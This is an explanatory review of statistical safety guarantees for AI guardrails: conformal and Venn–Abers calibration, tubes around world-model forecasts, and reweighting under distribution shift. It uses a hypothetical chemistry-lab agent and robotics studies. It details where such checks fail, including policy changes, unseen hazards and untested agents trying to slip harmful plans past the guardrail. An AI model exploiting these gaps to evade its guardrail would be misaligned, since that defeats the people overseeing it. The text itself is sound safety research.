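If the laboratory has a limited menu of steps, some will also repeat by chance. Lee and Barber (2021) show in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that, with n logged steps and M equally likely situations, the intervals can shrink towards zero length only if M is much smaller than n². The shortest possible length is then proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). The condition involves n² because n steps form about n²/2 pairs, each with a 1/M chance of matching. With 2,000 steps and 50 reagents, 20 volumes and 40 temperatures, M is 40,000 and about 50 pairs match. Intervals can become short even when the log contains only a small part of the menu, because the repeated situations can be used to estimate the predictor's typical error.

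Repeats are much less informative when harm is rare. If the harm probability is 0.001, we would expect only about 0.1 matching pairs with different outcomes, so the logs from A and B would still usually look alike. The procedure that Lee and Barber propose also has large constants, so with 2,000 steps and α = 5%, it returns the whole range from 0 to 1 however accurate the predictor is.

Two easier remedies do not help. The owners could record a million proposals without carrying them out, to learn how often each situation arises, but Lee and Barber show that their lower limit is the same even when those frequencies are known exactly. The owners could also replace the probability of harm with the expected loss. If the loss has no upper limit, any valid interval must contain each conceivable loss at least 1 − α of the time, even when situations repeat.

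### Averages over steps with similar scores

The owners can bound the average harm rate among steps that a predictor scores as about equally risky. They divide the scores into bins before the trial and compute a binomial limit for each bin. With five bins, setting δ to 0.01 for each keeps the overall confidence at 95%.

Suppose that 1,400 of the 2,000 trial steps scored below 0.01 and that two of them caused harm. The owners could then claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.60% of proposed steps with scores below 0.01 would cause harm. If 40 steps scored between 0.05 and 0.08 and one caused harm, the limit for that bin would be about 15%. The limit for the lowest bin is much more relevant to a decision about a low-scoring step than an average over all proposals.

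It still does not bound the risk of any single step. Barber uses the term "blur" for the average gap between a step's own harm probability and the average in its bin. Nobody can measure the blur without assumptions, because that would require knowing the individual probabilities. If the predictor does not account for metal traces, clean and contaminated flasks get the same score and fall in the same bin.

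Venn–Abers predictors, which Vovk and Ivan Petej introduced in 2014, choose the bins from the data. For each new step, the procedure

1. adds the step to the calibration set with the label "no harm",
2. fits the curve from scores to harm rates that best matches the data and never falls as the score rises,
3. reads off the curve's value for the new step, and
4. repeats all this with the label "harm".

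The fitted curve is made up of flat segments, which act as bins. Suppose that, whichever label the new step is given, it shares a segment with 500 trial steps, one of which caused harm. The two values are then 1/501 and 2/501, or about 0.2% and 0.4%.

The value that goes with the step's true label is perfectly calibrated. If the laboratory could collect all the steps for which that value was 0.4%, then 0.4% of them would cause harm. Nobody knows the true label in advance, so a cautious guardrail would use the higher value. The guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, averages over calibration sets. The interval from 0.2% to 0.4% is not a confidence interval for this flask's own harm probability.

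*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains the trade-off in choosing bins. With one case in each bin, the two values are 0 and 1, so the owners learn nothing. With a single bin, both values are close to the average harm rate for all steps, which was 2% in the trial. This is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same estimate for weighing salt as for heating peroxides. Between these extremes, the two values move closer together as the calibration set grows. With few cases, the owners can see the uncertainty in the wide gap between them.

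### Groups that the owners choose

The impossibility results also permit guarantees within particular groups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists these, along with separate calibration for each outcome, as partial ways around the impossibility.

An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 emails with a 5% error target. Over eight random splits of the data, it made errors on 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of genuine email. Calibrating separately for each kind brought both rates close to 5%. He recommends at least about 100 calibration cases in a typical group.

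Calibrating each group separately would let the laboratory claim a limit on each group's average harm rate, but not on the harm probability of each step in the group. A limit for peroxide steps, for example, would average over fairly safe dilute peroxides and more dangerous concentrated ones.

Groups can also overlap, since one step might involve a peroxide, a glass vessel and a temperature above 80 °C. Barber and colleagues describe a procedure that calibrates within each group and then applies the most cautious threshold of any group the step belongs to. They show that the procedure's usefulness depends on how complicated the collection of groups is. For example, each group might contain all steps within some distance of a central one, such as those within a few degrees and a few millilitres. If five measurements describe each step, the procedure can give useful results with enough data.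 If a neural network describes each step with 4,096 numbers, the groups are so flexible that, with 2,000 data points, the procedure can do essentially no better than a stricter average guarantee.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, describe a generalisation by Gibbs and colleagues that replaces groups with weights. The owners list weighting functions in advance, such as one that counts hotter steps more heavily, and the error rate stays within its target under each listed weighting. For linear functions, it also stays within the target under their combinations. The laboratory could then claim that its temperature ranges are wrong at most 5% of the time, even when hotter steps count more.

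### Approximate guarantees for each situation

Much recent work aims for guarantees that are exact on average and approximately right for each situation. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) sorts the methods into two main types. Some fit a model of how the errors vary across situations. Others give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one.

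*ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to conformal risk control, whose single threshold may be too strict for easy cases and too lenient for hard ones. It uses separate data to estimate how the expected loss in each situation falls as the threshold becomes stricter. It can then use these estimates to find the threshold that should meet any given risk budget in each situation. The user sets only the target for the average loss, and ordinary conformal risk control picks the largest budget that meets this target on the calibration cases.

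The average guarantee holds even if the estimates are bad, but the risk in a particular situation is close to the budget only if the estimates for that situation are accurate. In a test on images of polyps, the goal was to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. With a single threshold, the share missed rose steeply on difficult images, while ReCIRC kept it close to 10% at every level of difficulty. Across three synthetic and five real-data settings, ReCIRC had a lower average risk in the worst-off group than the methods it was compared with.

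This method would add little to the laboratory's guardrail. Blocking a step causes no loss under the agreed definition of harm, and the expected loss from allowing it is its harm probability. A budget of 0.5% therefore means allowing every step whose estimated harm probability is at most 0.5%, which is an ordinary threshold on a harm score. The method is more useful when losses are graded. If the guardrail reviewed whole plans, for example, the loss could be the share of hazardous steps it fails to flag. The owners could then guarantee an average loss of at most 10% over all plans, but for a particular plan the 10% would be only an estimate. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues suggest comparing actual losses with the budget within groups, which would show the owners where the estimates are wrong.

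Lee and Ren control the spread of error rates across situations. An ordinary guarantee limits the average error rate to, say, 5%, but the rate could still be 25% in a fifth of situations and zero in the rest. Their method limits a quantity such as the root mean square, which gives large error rates more weight. If the root mean square is at most 5%, at most 4% of situations can have an error rate above 25%. They replace the error rate at each point with an average over its neighbourhood, so that the limit holds exactly for any distribution and any sample size.

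For the laboratory's temperature forecasts, the owners could claim that the prediction ranges are often wrong in only a few neighbourhoods, but they could not tell whether the flask in front of them is in one of those neighbourhoods.

### Assuming that similar steps carry similar risks

The owners can bound the harm probability for one flask if they assume that it changes slowly between similar steps. Suppose chemists are confident that it varies by at most 0.1 percentage points between any two steps that use the same reagents and differ by no more than 1 °C and 0.1 ml. The robots then carry out 2,995 steps within those limits of the proposed step, and none causes harm. If the proposed step had a harm probability above 0.2%, each of those steps would have had one above 0.1%, and the chance of seeing no harm would have been less than 5%. The owners can therefore claim, with 95% confidence,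 that the proposed step's harm probability is at most 0.2%.

Such claims require more data when each step takes more measurements to describe. Barber cites a standard result that, if the probability changes at a limited rate as the measurements change, the typical error of a nearest-neighbour estimate falls in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of measurements. With five measurements, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Fitting a formula with a few unknown constants, such as a logistic curve, takes far less data, but the estimate may be badly wrong if the formula is wrong.

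The data cannot establish the smoothness assumption. Lee and Barber note that the best possible intervals for smooth functions are available only when the degree of smoothness is known in advance. The owners would have to justify the assumption from chemistry, and it is least plausible near the temperature at which a reaction begins to heat itself out of control, where they would most want the bound.

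## What have these methods achieved on learned world models?

So far the guardrail has checked one step at a time, but an agent usually proposes a plan, and a plan can be dangerous even when each step looks harmless. For example, adding a little reagent to a cool flask may be safe, but a third addition can burst the flask after the first two have warmed it. Checking a plan requires forecasting several steps ahead, and because each forecast feeds into the next, early errors carry forward. Most experiments on this problem come from robotics, where several groups have added statistical guarantees to learned world models that control vehicles and robot arms, mostly in simulation.

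### A tube around the predicted path

Suppose each plan has three steps and the predictor forecasts the flask's temperature after each one. The owners have logs of 99 complete runs that were not used in training and want 90% coverage, so α = 0.1.

Each of the 99 runs counts as one calibration case and gets one score, although it contains three forecast errors. The 297 errors are not exchangeable because errors from the same run resemble each other more than errors from different runs. For example, if one bottle of reagent was contaminated, all three forecasts in that run were probably too low. The runs are exchangeable if their order carries no information.

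1. Using other data, the owners measure a typical error for each step, say 1 °C, 2 °C and 4 °C. These are the scales.
2. For each calibration run, they divide each error by its scale and keep the largest result. A run with errors of 1.5 °C, 1 °C and 8 °C gives 1.5, 0.5 and 2, so its score is 2.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 2.5.
4. They multiply each scale by 2.5, which gives margins of 2.5 °C, 5 °C and 10 °C.

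The margins form a tube around the predicted path. If the forecasts for a new plan are 40 °C, 55 °C and 70 °C, the tube runs from 37.5 to 42.5 °C, then from 50 to 60 °C, then from 60 to 80 °C. With a safety limit of 75 °C, the guardrail rejects this plan even though every forecast is below the limit. A gentler plan with forecasts of 40 °C, 50 °C and 60 °C passes, because its tube never goes above 70 °C.

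The new run's score is at most 2.5 with probability at least 90%, by the same ranking argument as for a single forecast. If the largest scaled error is within the threshold, all three are, so the real temperature stays inside the tube at every step.

Three separate thresholds with 90% coverage each might all hold only 70% of the time, because they could fail on different runs. The owners could use a union bound, dividing the allowed 10% error rate among the steps and taking the 97th smallest of the 99 errors at each step. With a ten-step plan they would need the largest error at every step, and with eleven steps the margins would be infinite. A single score per run has no such limit on the number of steps, although its threshold usually rises as plans get longer.

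In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) also consider the union bound too conservative. They use a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that chooses the scales to minimise the threshold on a set of held-out runs. The coverage guarantee still holds if these runs are separate from the calibration runs.

### Parking with a tube

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) built a planner that parks simulated vehicles using images from an overhead camera. Their world model, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how steering and speed commands will change that list. Since the list does not directly give the vehicle's position, a second network converts the predictions into a path. A third network marks obstacles and other forbidden areas in the current image.

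The conformal score is the largest scaled error in the final path across all times in the plan and all coordinates of the vehicle's position and heading, so it includes errors from both the world model and the conversion. Calibration used 1,000 held-out trajectories with α = 0.05, and plans covered 4.8 or 6.4 seconds in blocks of 0.2 seconds.

The planner generates hundreds of candidate plans in each of several rounds. A shield, a guardrail that can also substitute a safe alternative, checks how far the vehicle could follow each plan and then stop, with the whole tube staying clear of forbidden areas. It keeps the longest part that passes and adds the stop at the end. The planner then averages the candidates, giving more weight to the better ones, and runs the shield again on the result. The second check is necessary because the average of two safe plans can be unsafe. For example, if one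 plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may go straight into it.

The test had 96 parking scenarios in each of three settings. The table shows the share in which the vehicle parked successfully.

| Version of the planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car in a photorealistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield that checks only the predicted path | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
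| Shield that checks the whole tube | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

When the shield checked the whole tube, none of the 288 trials ended in a collision, a jackknifed trailer or a vehicle outside the permitted area. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials ended in one of these violations. When the shield checked only the predicted path, some violations occurred in the two simpler settings. The cautious version also parked more often, although calibration usually makes a system less useful.

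The conformal guarantee explains only part of this result. It gives a 95% probability that one plan is safe if the vehicle follows it to the end without replanning. But the real system replans every 0.2 seconds, so one 25.4-second tractor-trailer manoeuvre used about 127 plans. If each plan could fail 5% of the time, a union bound over 127 plans would give no guarantee for the whole manoeuvre.

The guarantee has other conditions. Calibration covers only errors in the vehicle's motion, so the map of forbidden areas must be conservative independently of it. The shield checks safety only at the end of each block, and a vehicle at the top speed of 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres between checks. Obstacles must stay still, which excludes drivers who react to the vehicle. The calibration runs used actions recorded from an expert or an existing controller, but the planner selects the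 new plan using the predictor's own forecasts. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the selected plan only if it is still exchangeable with the calibration runs.

The 288 trials also give an upper limit on the violation rate that doesn't depend on any of the above. If the trials were independent draws from the situations the vehicle will face, the binomial method puts this limit at about 1.0%, with 95% confidence. The limit covers replanning and mapping errors because it is based on the outcomes of whole trials.

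### A tube in compressed space

Some objects, such as a rope held by two robot arms, can take many shapes and have no simple position to draw a tube around. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) therefore draw the tube directly in the world model's compressed space, using a method they call SLS².

The method first calibrates the error of a single predicted step. The calibrated region is an ellipsoid, so it can allow larger errors in some directions than in others. To cover a plan of T steps with total failure probability δ, each step is allowed a failure probability of δ/T. The planner then computes how an error at each step would spread through later steps, given that a feedback controller will partly correct it. This gives a tube of states the system could reach.

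The planner also tightens the safety constraint by requiring the predicted path to stay at least the tube's width away from unsafe states. Since the compressed numbers have no labels such as "height", a small classifier learns to separate safe images from unsafe ones. Its threshold is set using only unsafe examples, like that of the guardrail calibrated on 99 harmful steps. Another constraint keeps the tube inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states, so the planner does not rely on the model in unfamiliar states.

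The three simulated tasks had safety constraints. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain joint angles, a gripper carrying a cube had to stay below 9 centimetres, and two arms had to lift a rope over a bump. The table shows the share of trials that stayed safe. SLS² had 35 trials per task.

| Planner | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Applies it to the predicted path | 100% | 31% | 69% |
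| Applies it to the whole tube (SLS²) | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The tube made no difference to safety in the arm task but a large difference in the cube task. It slightly lowered the success rate in the rope task, where SLS² reached the goal in 89% of trials, compared with 100% for the planner that ignored the constraint.

The tested guarantee was weaker than these figures suggest. Nath and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the arm and the cube, but to 0.4 for the rope. If α is the error budget for a whole plan, a rope plan is guaranteed to stay inside its tube with a probability of only 60%. If it is the budget for each step, a union bound over the ten steps gives no guarantee. The theorem also covers only the tube, so the safety classifier's errors would add to the failure probability.

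The source of the calibration data is also unclear. The main text says the calibration transitions came from a held-out part of the dataset, but an appendix says they came from the same expert runs that trained the models. If the same transitions served both purposes, the calibrated errors are probably too small, and the guarantee does not hold. Half of the rope dataset's 80,000 transitions set the threshold. Runs averaged about 80 steps, so those 40,000 transitions would amount to only about 500 full runs, and transitions from the same run are not independent.

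Thirty-five trials are too few to settle the matter. Two of the 35 cube trials were unsafe, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 17%. The rope trials had no failures, but their upper limit is still about 8%. The researchers also tested their planner on two real robot arms holding a rope, but only in the version without the tube.

### From a plan to a policy

A laboratory might prefer to certify a policy, a fixed rule for choosing the next step, and then reuse it. Ma and colleagues aim for a policy that stays safe for an entire run of K steps with a chosen probability. They train a neural network to predict the next state and use conformal prediction to bound its errors at each step. They then use reachability analysis to calculate every state the system could reach if the errors stay within those bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the run is safe with the chosen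 probability. A separate statistical bound accounts for the unknown distribution of starting states.

They train the predictor and the policy together, so the policy learns to stay where its safety can be verified for longer. Across seven settings, including balancing a pole, following a lane and flying a drone, they report stronger provable guarantees than the other safe-learning methods they tested, along with high task performance.

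A fixed policy makes exchangeability easier to defend, because the owners can calibrate on runs of the policy they intend to deploy. If they retrain the policy, they need new calibration runs.

### Counting accidents in simulated futures

A PAC-style alternative is to simulate many possible futures inside the world model and count how many break a safety rule. Approximate model-based shielding, which Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli introduced in 2023 and tested on Atari games, does this for reinforcement-learning agents. If too many futures break the rule, the shield replaces the agent's action with one from a backup policy.

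Simulations are easy to run in large numbers, so the sampling error can be small. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent simulated futures are enough to estimate the probability of an accident under the model to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The estimate also applies to the agent's present situation, because a world model can restart from the same state as often as the user wants. A log of real steps cannot provide such an estimate when situations never repeat.

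However, this estimate assumes that the world model is correct. If the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by up to one percentage point at each step, the accident probability over 20 steps could be wrong by up to 20 points. More simulations do not reduce this error. That would take a conditional guarantee on the model's errors, which data alone cannot provide.

### Calibrating the predicted chance of safety

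Another approach compares the predicted probability of safety with actual outcomes. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, studied a simulated racing car and a cart that balances a pole, both steered by neural networks whose only input is images. The predictor uses the most recent images to estimate the probability that the system will be safe a certain number of frames later. In one version, a world model forecasts the future image and a second network classifies that image as safe or unsafe.

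Calibration begins by sorting held-out cases by predicted chance and dividing them into bins of equal size. The procedure then

1. draws a batch of cases from one bin, with replacement,
2. measures the gap between the batch's average predicted chance and the share of its cases that were really safe,
3. repeats this many times, and
4. uses a high conformal quantile of the gaps as the error bound for that bin.

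If the predictions in a batch average 90% and the system was safe in 84% of the cases, the gap is six percentage points.

The algorithm printed in 2024 seems to choose the wrong quantile. With 100 batches and a 5% error target, it selects the 49th smallest gap, which would cover a new batch only about half the time. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) gives the standard rule, which selects the 96th smallest. The paper also adds a physical test in which donkey cars, small cars driven by camera, had to stay in the right-hand lane.

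For the racing car, this study used three held-out sets of 60,000 samples each, one to choose the calibration method, one to compute the bounds and one for testing. With a 95% target, the bounds covered the error in 96.2% of cases for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the donkey car. On average, they extended 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points on each side of the prediction. For example, if the racing car's predicted chance of staying on the track is 95%, the interval starts at about 86%.

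These bounds are too wide to rule out rare harms. Even if the predictor gives a 100% chance of safety, a margin of 4.1 points allows a harm probability of up to 4.1%. The guarantee also covers only averages within a bin of the same dataset, a limitation Barber calls blur.

The 2025 study also found a problem specific to world models. The network that classified images of the racing car as safe or unsafe was very accurate on real images, misclassifying only 0.4% of the unsafe ones. On 500 forecast images that looked very different from the training images, it misclassified 53% of the unsafe ones. The forecasts were distorted, and the network had never learned to judge distorted images.

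Adjusting the network for each image reduced this to 7%. The method makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating or recolouring it, and changes the network slightly so that it gives a consistent, confident answer for all of them. This needs no safety labels. Changing a predictor after calibration normally voids the guarantee, but if every image, including those in the calibration set, goes through the same adjustment from the same starting network, the whole procedure is still one fixed predictor.

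Longer forecasts remained difficult. The most accurate forecaster for the racing car labeled 18% of unsafe cases as safe at 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180 frames ahead. Mao and colleagues conclude that a calibrated probability is a better output than a yes-or-no answer when the future is this uncertain.

### Dangers that the sensors cannot see

All these predictors need images that contain the relevant information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when the images lack it, using a real robot arm and two cooking tasks.

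In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72 °C. A colour camera shows melting but not temperature. With a world model trained on colour images alone, the safety system failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

A simple classifier using the colour images was 87% accurate at telling whether the wax was too hot, largely because most images showed safe wax. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also estimated that colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while infrared images removed about 80%.

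Training the world model to predict infrared images as well, from colour images alone, improved the colour-only system without adding a sensor to the finished robot. The system lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't determine the temperature, so it acted earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

The second task tested calibration. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as harm. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once in 50 trials.

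Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy then calibrated a guardrail for each model on 50 spills, with a target of missing at most 12% of them. The cut-off on the predicted spill probability was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. They tested each guardrail on 50 new trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Model | Full bottle: share of pours allowed | Empty bottle: share of pours allowed |
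|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both guardrails missed 14% of spills, which is consistent with the 12% target given only 50 trials. The colour-only guardrail did so by refusing almost everything. It allowed empty bottles hardly more often than full ones, because the two looked alike. If a score is unrelated to whether the bottle is full, any cut-off that stops 88% of spills will also stop about 88% of harmless pours.

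The same problem arises in the laboratory, where no sensor detects traces of metal. If the harms in its calibration set are representative, a wrapper can keep the miss rate at its target, but only by blocking many harmless steps. A test for metal would therefore help the chemists more than a larger calibration set.

Someone must also be able to recognise the harm afterwards. The researchers used the infrared camera to label overheated wax. With colour images alone, some overheated pans would have been labelled safe in the calibration set, and the guarantee would have covered only visible harm.

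### What cheap trials can establish

The studies differ in what they calibrated and in what their percentages mean.

| Study | What the method wrapped | Source of the calibration data | Guaranteed level | What counted as harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues (2025) | Predicted chance of being safe some frames later | Runs under the system's own controller | 95%, for the average error in a bin | Leaving the track or lane, or a pole tilting more than 6° |
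| Nath and colleagues | Error of one predicted step, and a safety classifier | Expert or scripted runs, possibly the training runs | 90% for arm and cube, 60% for rope, if α covers a whole plan | Forbidden joint angle, gripper too high, rope too low over the bump |
| Kim, Yuceel and colleagues | Error of the whole predicted path | Held-out runs with an expert's or controller's actions | 95%, for one plan without replanning | Collision, jackknifing, leaving the permitted area |
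| Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy | Cut-off on the predicted chance of a spill | 50 spills by the robot without a guardrail | 88% of spills stopped | More than five grains of rice spilled |

The evidence that calibration helps is fairly good for short tasks that a robot can easily repeat. In the parking and cube experiments, the same planner had far fewer accidents with a calibrated margin than without one. The formal guarantees are weaker evidence because the planners mostly operated outside the conditions that the theorems require.

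An owner with such a task can often get a firmer guarantee by freezing the whole system, including the planner and shield, and running it on cases not used in its development. The tube helps make accidents rare, and the binomial limit then gives a certified upper bound on their rate.

A laboratory would need much lower failure rates than the 5% to 40% that these planners allowed per plan. If it ran ten plans a day with 95% tubes and every departure from the tube caused an accident, it could have an accident every two days on average. The researchers could collect as many accidents as they needed because theirs were only simulated collisions or spilled rice.

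The planning tasks were also simpler than chemistry. In the parking, arm, cube and rope tasks, an action was a list of two to five numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle, while a laboratory agent can choose among thousands of reagents and combine them in new ways. None of the studies applied these methods to a learned Bayesian predictor that weighs competing theories, and none used an agent trying to get a harmful plan past the guardrail.

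## What happens when conditions change after calibration?

The owners' bounds describe the laboratory as it was during the trial. By autumn, a new project may have changed the mix of steps, the solvent may come from another supplier, and the owners may have replaced the agent. Any of these changes can make a bound wrong, even if the predictor and threshold stay the same. The changes considered here don't depend on the calibration data. An agent that picks its steps using the calibrated predictor is harder to deal with, because the calibration data then influence which steps come next.

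### How much coverage a shift can cost

If the distribution of cases changes after calibration, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old distribution and the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event, and coverage is the probability of one such event.

Suppose one step in ten used peroxides during the trial, half do now, and nothing else has changed. The distance is 40 percentage points, so temperature ranges that covered 90% of steps in the trial could now cover as few as 50%. This happens if every forecast error on a peroxide step is larger than every error on a step in water. The threshold for 90% coverage is then about the largest error on a water step, so the ranges miss every peroxide step.

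The penalty is added to the error rate, so it can be a substantial increase when the tolerated error rate is extremely low, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The 2,000-step trial put an upper limit of 0.59% on the harm rate. If one step in a hundred is now of a different kind, the distance can be one percentage point, which would raise the limit to 1.59%.

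The distance can also exaggerate the problem. If the supplier prints a new logo on its bottles, the logo could distinguish every new image from every old one. The distance between the two sets of images would then be 100%, even though the forecasts may be as accurate as before. Barber and colleagues state their bound in terms of the scores because a change that doesn't affect the size of the errors doesn't affect the scores. But the owners can't compare the scores until they have seen outcomes under the new conditions.

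### Reweighting the calibration cases

In the peroxide example, only the mix of steps has changed, and the chemistry of each step is the same. This is covariate shift, in which the frequencies of situations and actions change but the probabilities of outcomes for a given situation and action stay the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore coverage by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the frequency of such cases in deployment divided by their frequency in calibration. The weight is 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a peroxide step and 0.5/0.9, or 5/9, for a water step.

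Suppose the 999 calibration steps include 99 peroxide steps and 900 water steps.

1. Add up the weights of the calibration steps. Here 99 × 5 + 900 × 5/9 = 995.
2. Add the weight of the new step, treating its error as infinite. For a new peroxide step, the total is 1,000.
3. Take as the threshold the smallest error for which the steps with that error or less hold at least 90% of the total weight.

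At most 100 units of weight can then lie above the threshold. The new step accounts for five of them and the 19 largest peroxide errors for the other 95, so the threshold is the 20th largest peroxide error. The error on a new peroxide step is within the threshold 80% of the time, and the error on a water step almost always is, which brings average coverage back to 90%. The guarantee is still marginal, and a chemist who works only with peroxides gets 80% coverage.

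Reweighting makes the calibration set behave like a smaller one. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², where w stands for the weights. In the example it gives about 360, so the 999 steps determine the threshold about as precisely as 360 unweighted steps would.

The owners rarely know the likelihood ratio exactly, but they can estimate it without seeing any outcomes. They train a classifier to distinguish between logged trial steps and recently proposed ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a step an 80% probability of being recent, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

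Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils, each described by five numbers. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers. Estimating the weights with a classifier is much harder when thousands of numbers describe each step, because trial and deployment can differ in many more ways.

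The same weights apply to harms, so if all six that got past the guardrail in the trial involved peroxides, each now counts five times and the estimated harm rate rises from 0.30% to 1.5%. No kind of step has become more than five times as common, so the harm rate can't have risen more than fivefold. The binomial limit of 0.59% therefore becomes about 3%, still with 95% confidence.

### Steps that the trial never included

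The method requires that every kind of step that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in calibration. If the agent starts using pressurized gases and the trial had none, the log has no such steps to give more weight to. The likelihood ratio for those steps is infinite, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

A step that was possible but very rare in the trial causes a milder version of the problem. In the example, if a new step's weight is more than about 110, it alone holds over a tenth of the total. The threshold is then infinite and the prediction set contains every temperature. This failure is at least safe, because a guardrail can block a step whose range is infinite. But the threshold becomes infinite only if the estimated weight is high enough, and users often cap their estimates. In the aerofoil test, one classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from the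 shifted set, which implied an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical problems, which keeps every weight below 100.

A change of agent is also a shift. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) uses data gathered under an old policy to predict the outcome of a situation under a new one, before the new policy has chosen an action. The method weights each logged case by how much more likely its outcome is under the new policy than under the old one. Only the outcomes under the two policies need to overlap, so in principle the method could handle an action that the old agent never took, if the result resembled something in the log. The weight would then depend on a learned model's forecast for that action, which the log has no data to check. The paper shows that errors in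 the weights reduce coverage by at most half their average size under the old policy.

### A frozen world model under a new policy

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, applied reweighting to a published learned world model, which they left unchanged. The model predicts how a compressed camera image will change when a robot arm moves. Their data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 recorded episodes in which a real arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. The nonconformity score was the distance between the predicted and the actual compressed image.

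Mittal and Gupta made small arm movements more common in calibration and large ones more common in deployment, and varied the strength of this shift. Larger movements had larger prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.80. At the strongest shift, the likelihood ratio ranged from about 0.05 to 20. Each trial drew 500 transitions for calibration and 10,000 for testing, with replacement, and they ran 50 trials at each strength. The table shows average coverage with a target of 90%.

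| Total variation distance | Ordinary conformal | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, ordinary 90% sets covered only 55.0% of cases, although the model and the robot's physics had not changed. Learned weights raised coverage to 90.9%, almost the same as the 91.0% with the true weights, and made the sets about 36% wider.

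Reweighting also reduced the effective sample size from 500 to 73. By the formula for unweighted samples, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would be about 1.3 percentage points with 500 cases and 3.5 points with 73. An owner with a single calibration set could therefore get coverage several points below the target even after reweighting correctly.

Capping the weights at 5 kept a few cases from dominating and raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. Mittal and Gupta explain the drop with a bound. Any set of weights is exactly right for some deployment distribution, so coverage falls short of the target by at most the total variation distance between that distribution and the real one. Capping increased this distance from 0.9% for the learned weights to 18.7%, because the capped weights were right for a deployment with fewer large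 movements than the real one.

The experiment shows clearly that a change of policy can invalidate a world model's error bounds, but it is weaker evidence that reweighting would work in a laboratory. Calibration and deployment drew on the same small pool of 192 transitions, so deployment never included a new object or a new kind of movement. The shift was artificial and depended on a single number. Mittal and Gupta gave that number to the classifier, which also used the correct formula for this shift. Each transition kept its recorded outcome, so the consequences of an action could not change.

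The guarantee covers one step at a time. A new policy also changes which states the system reaches, so the weight must include a second factor for how much more often each state occurs under the new policy. For a guarantee over a whole plan, the ratios for the actions multiply. If the new agent is five times as likely as the old one to take each of five actions, the plan's weight is 3,125, and a log of ordinary size will contain few or no such plans.

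### When the same action has different consequences

Suppose instead that the agent proposes exactly the same steps as in the trial, but the new supplier's reagent contains traces of metal that raise the harm probability of one step from 1% to 31%. Every step is as common as before, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. A classifier that compares proposed steps with logged ones finds no difference either. The trial data were collected with the old reagent, so no weighting of them can reveal the new harm rate.

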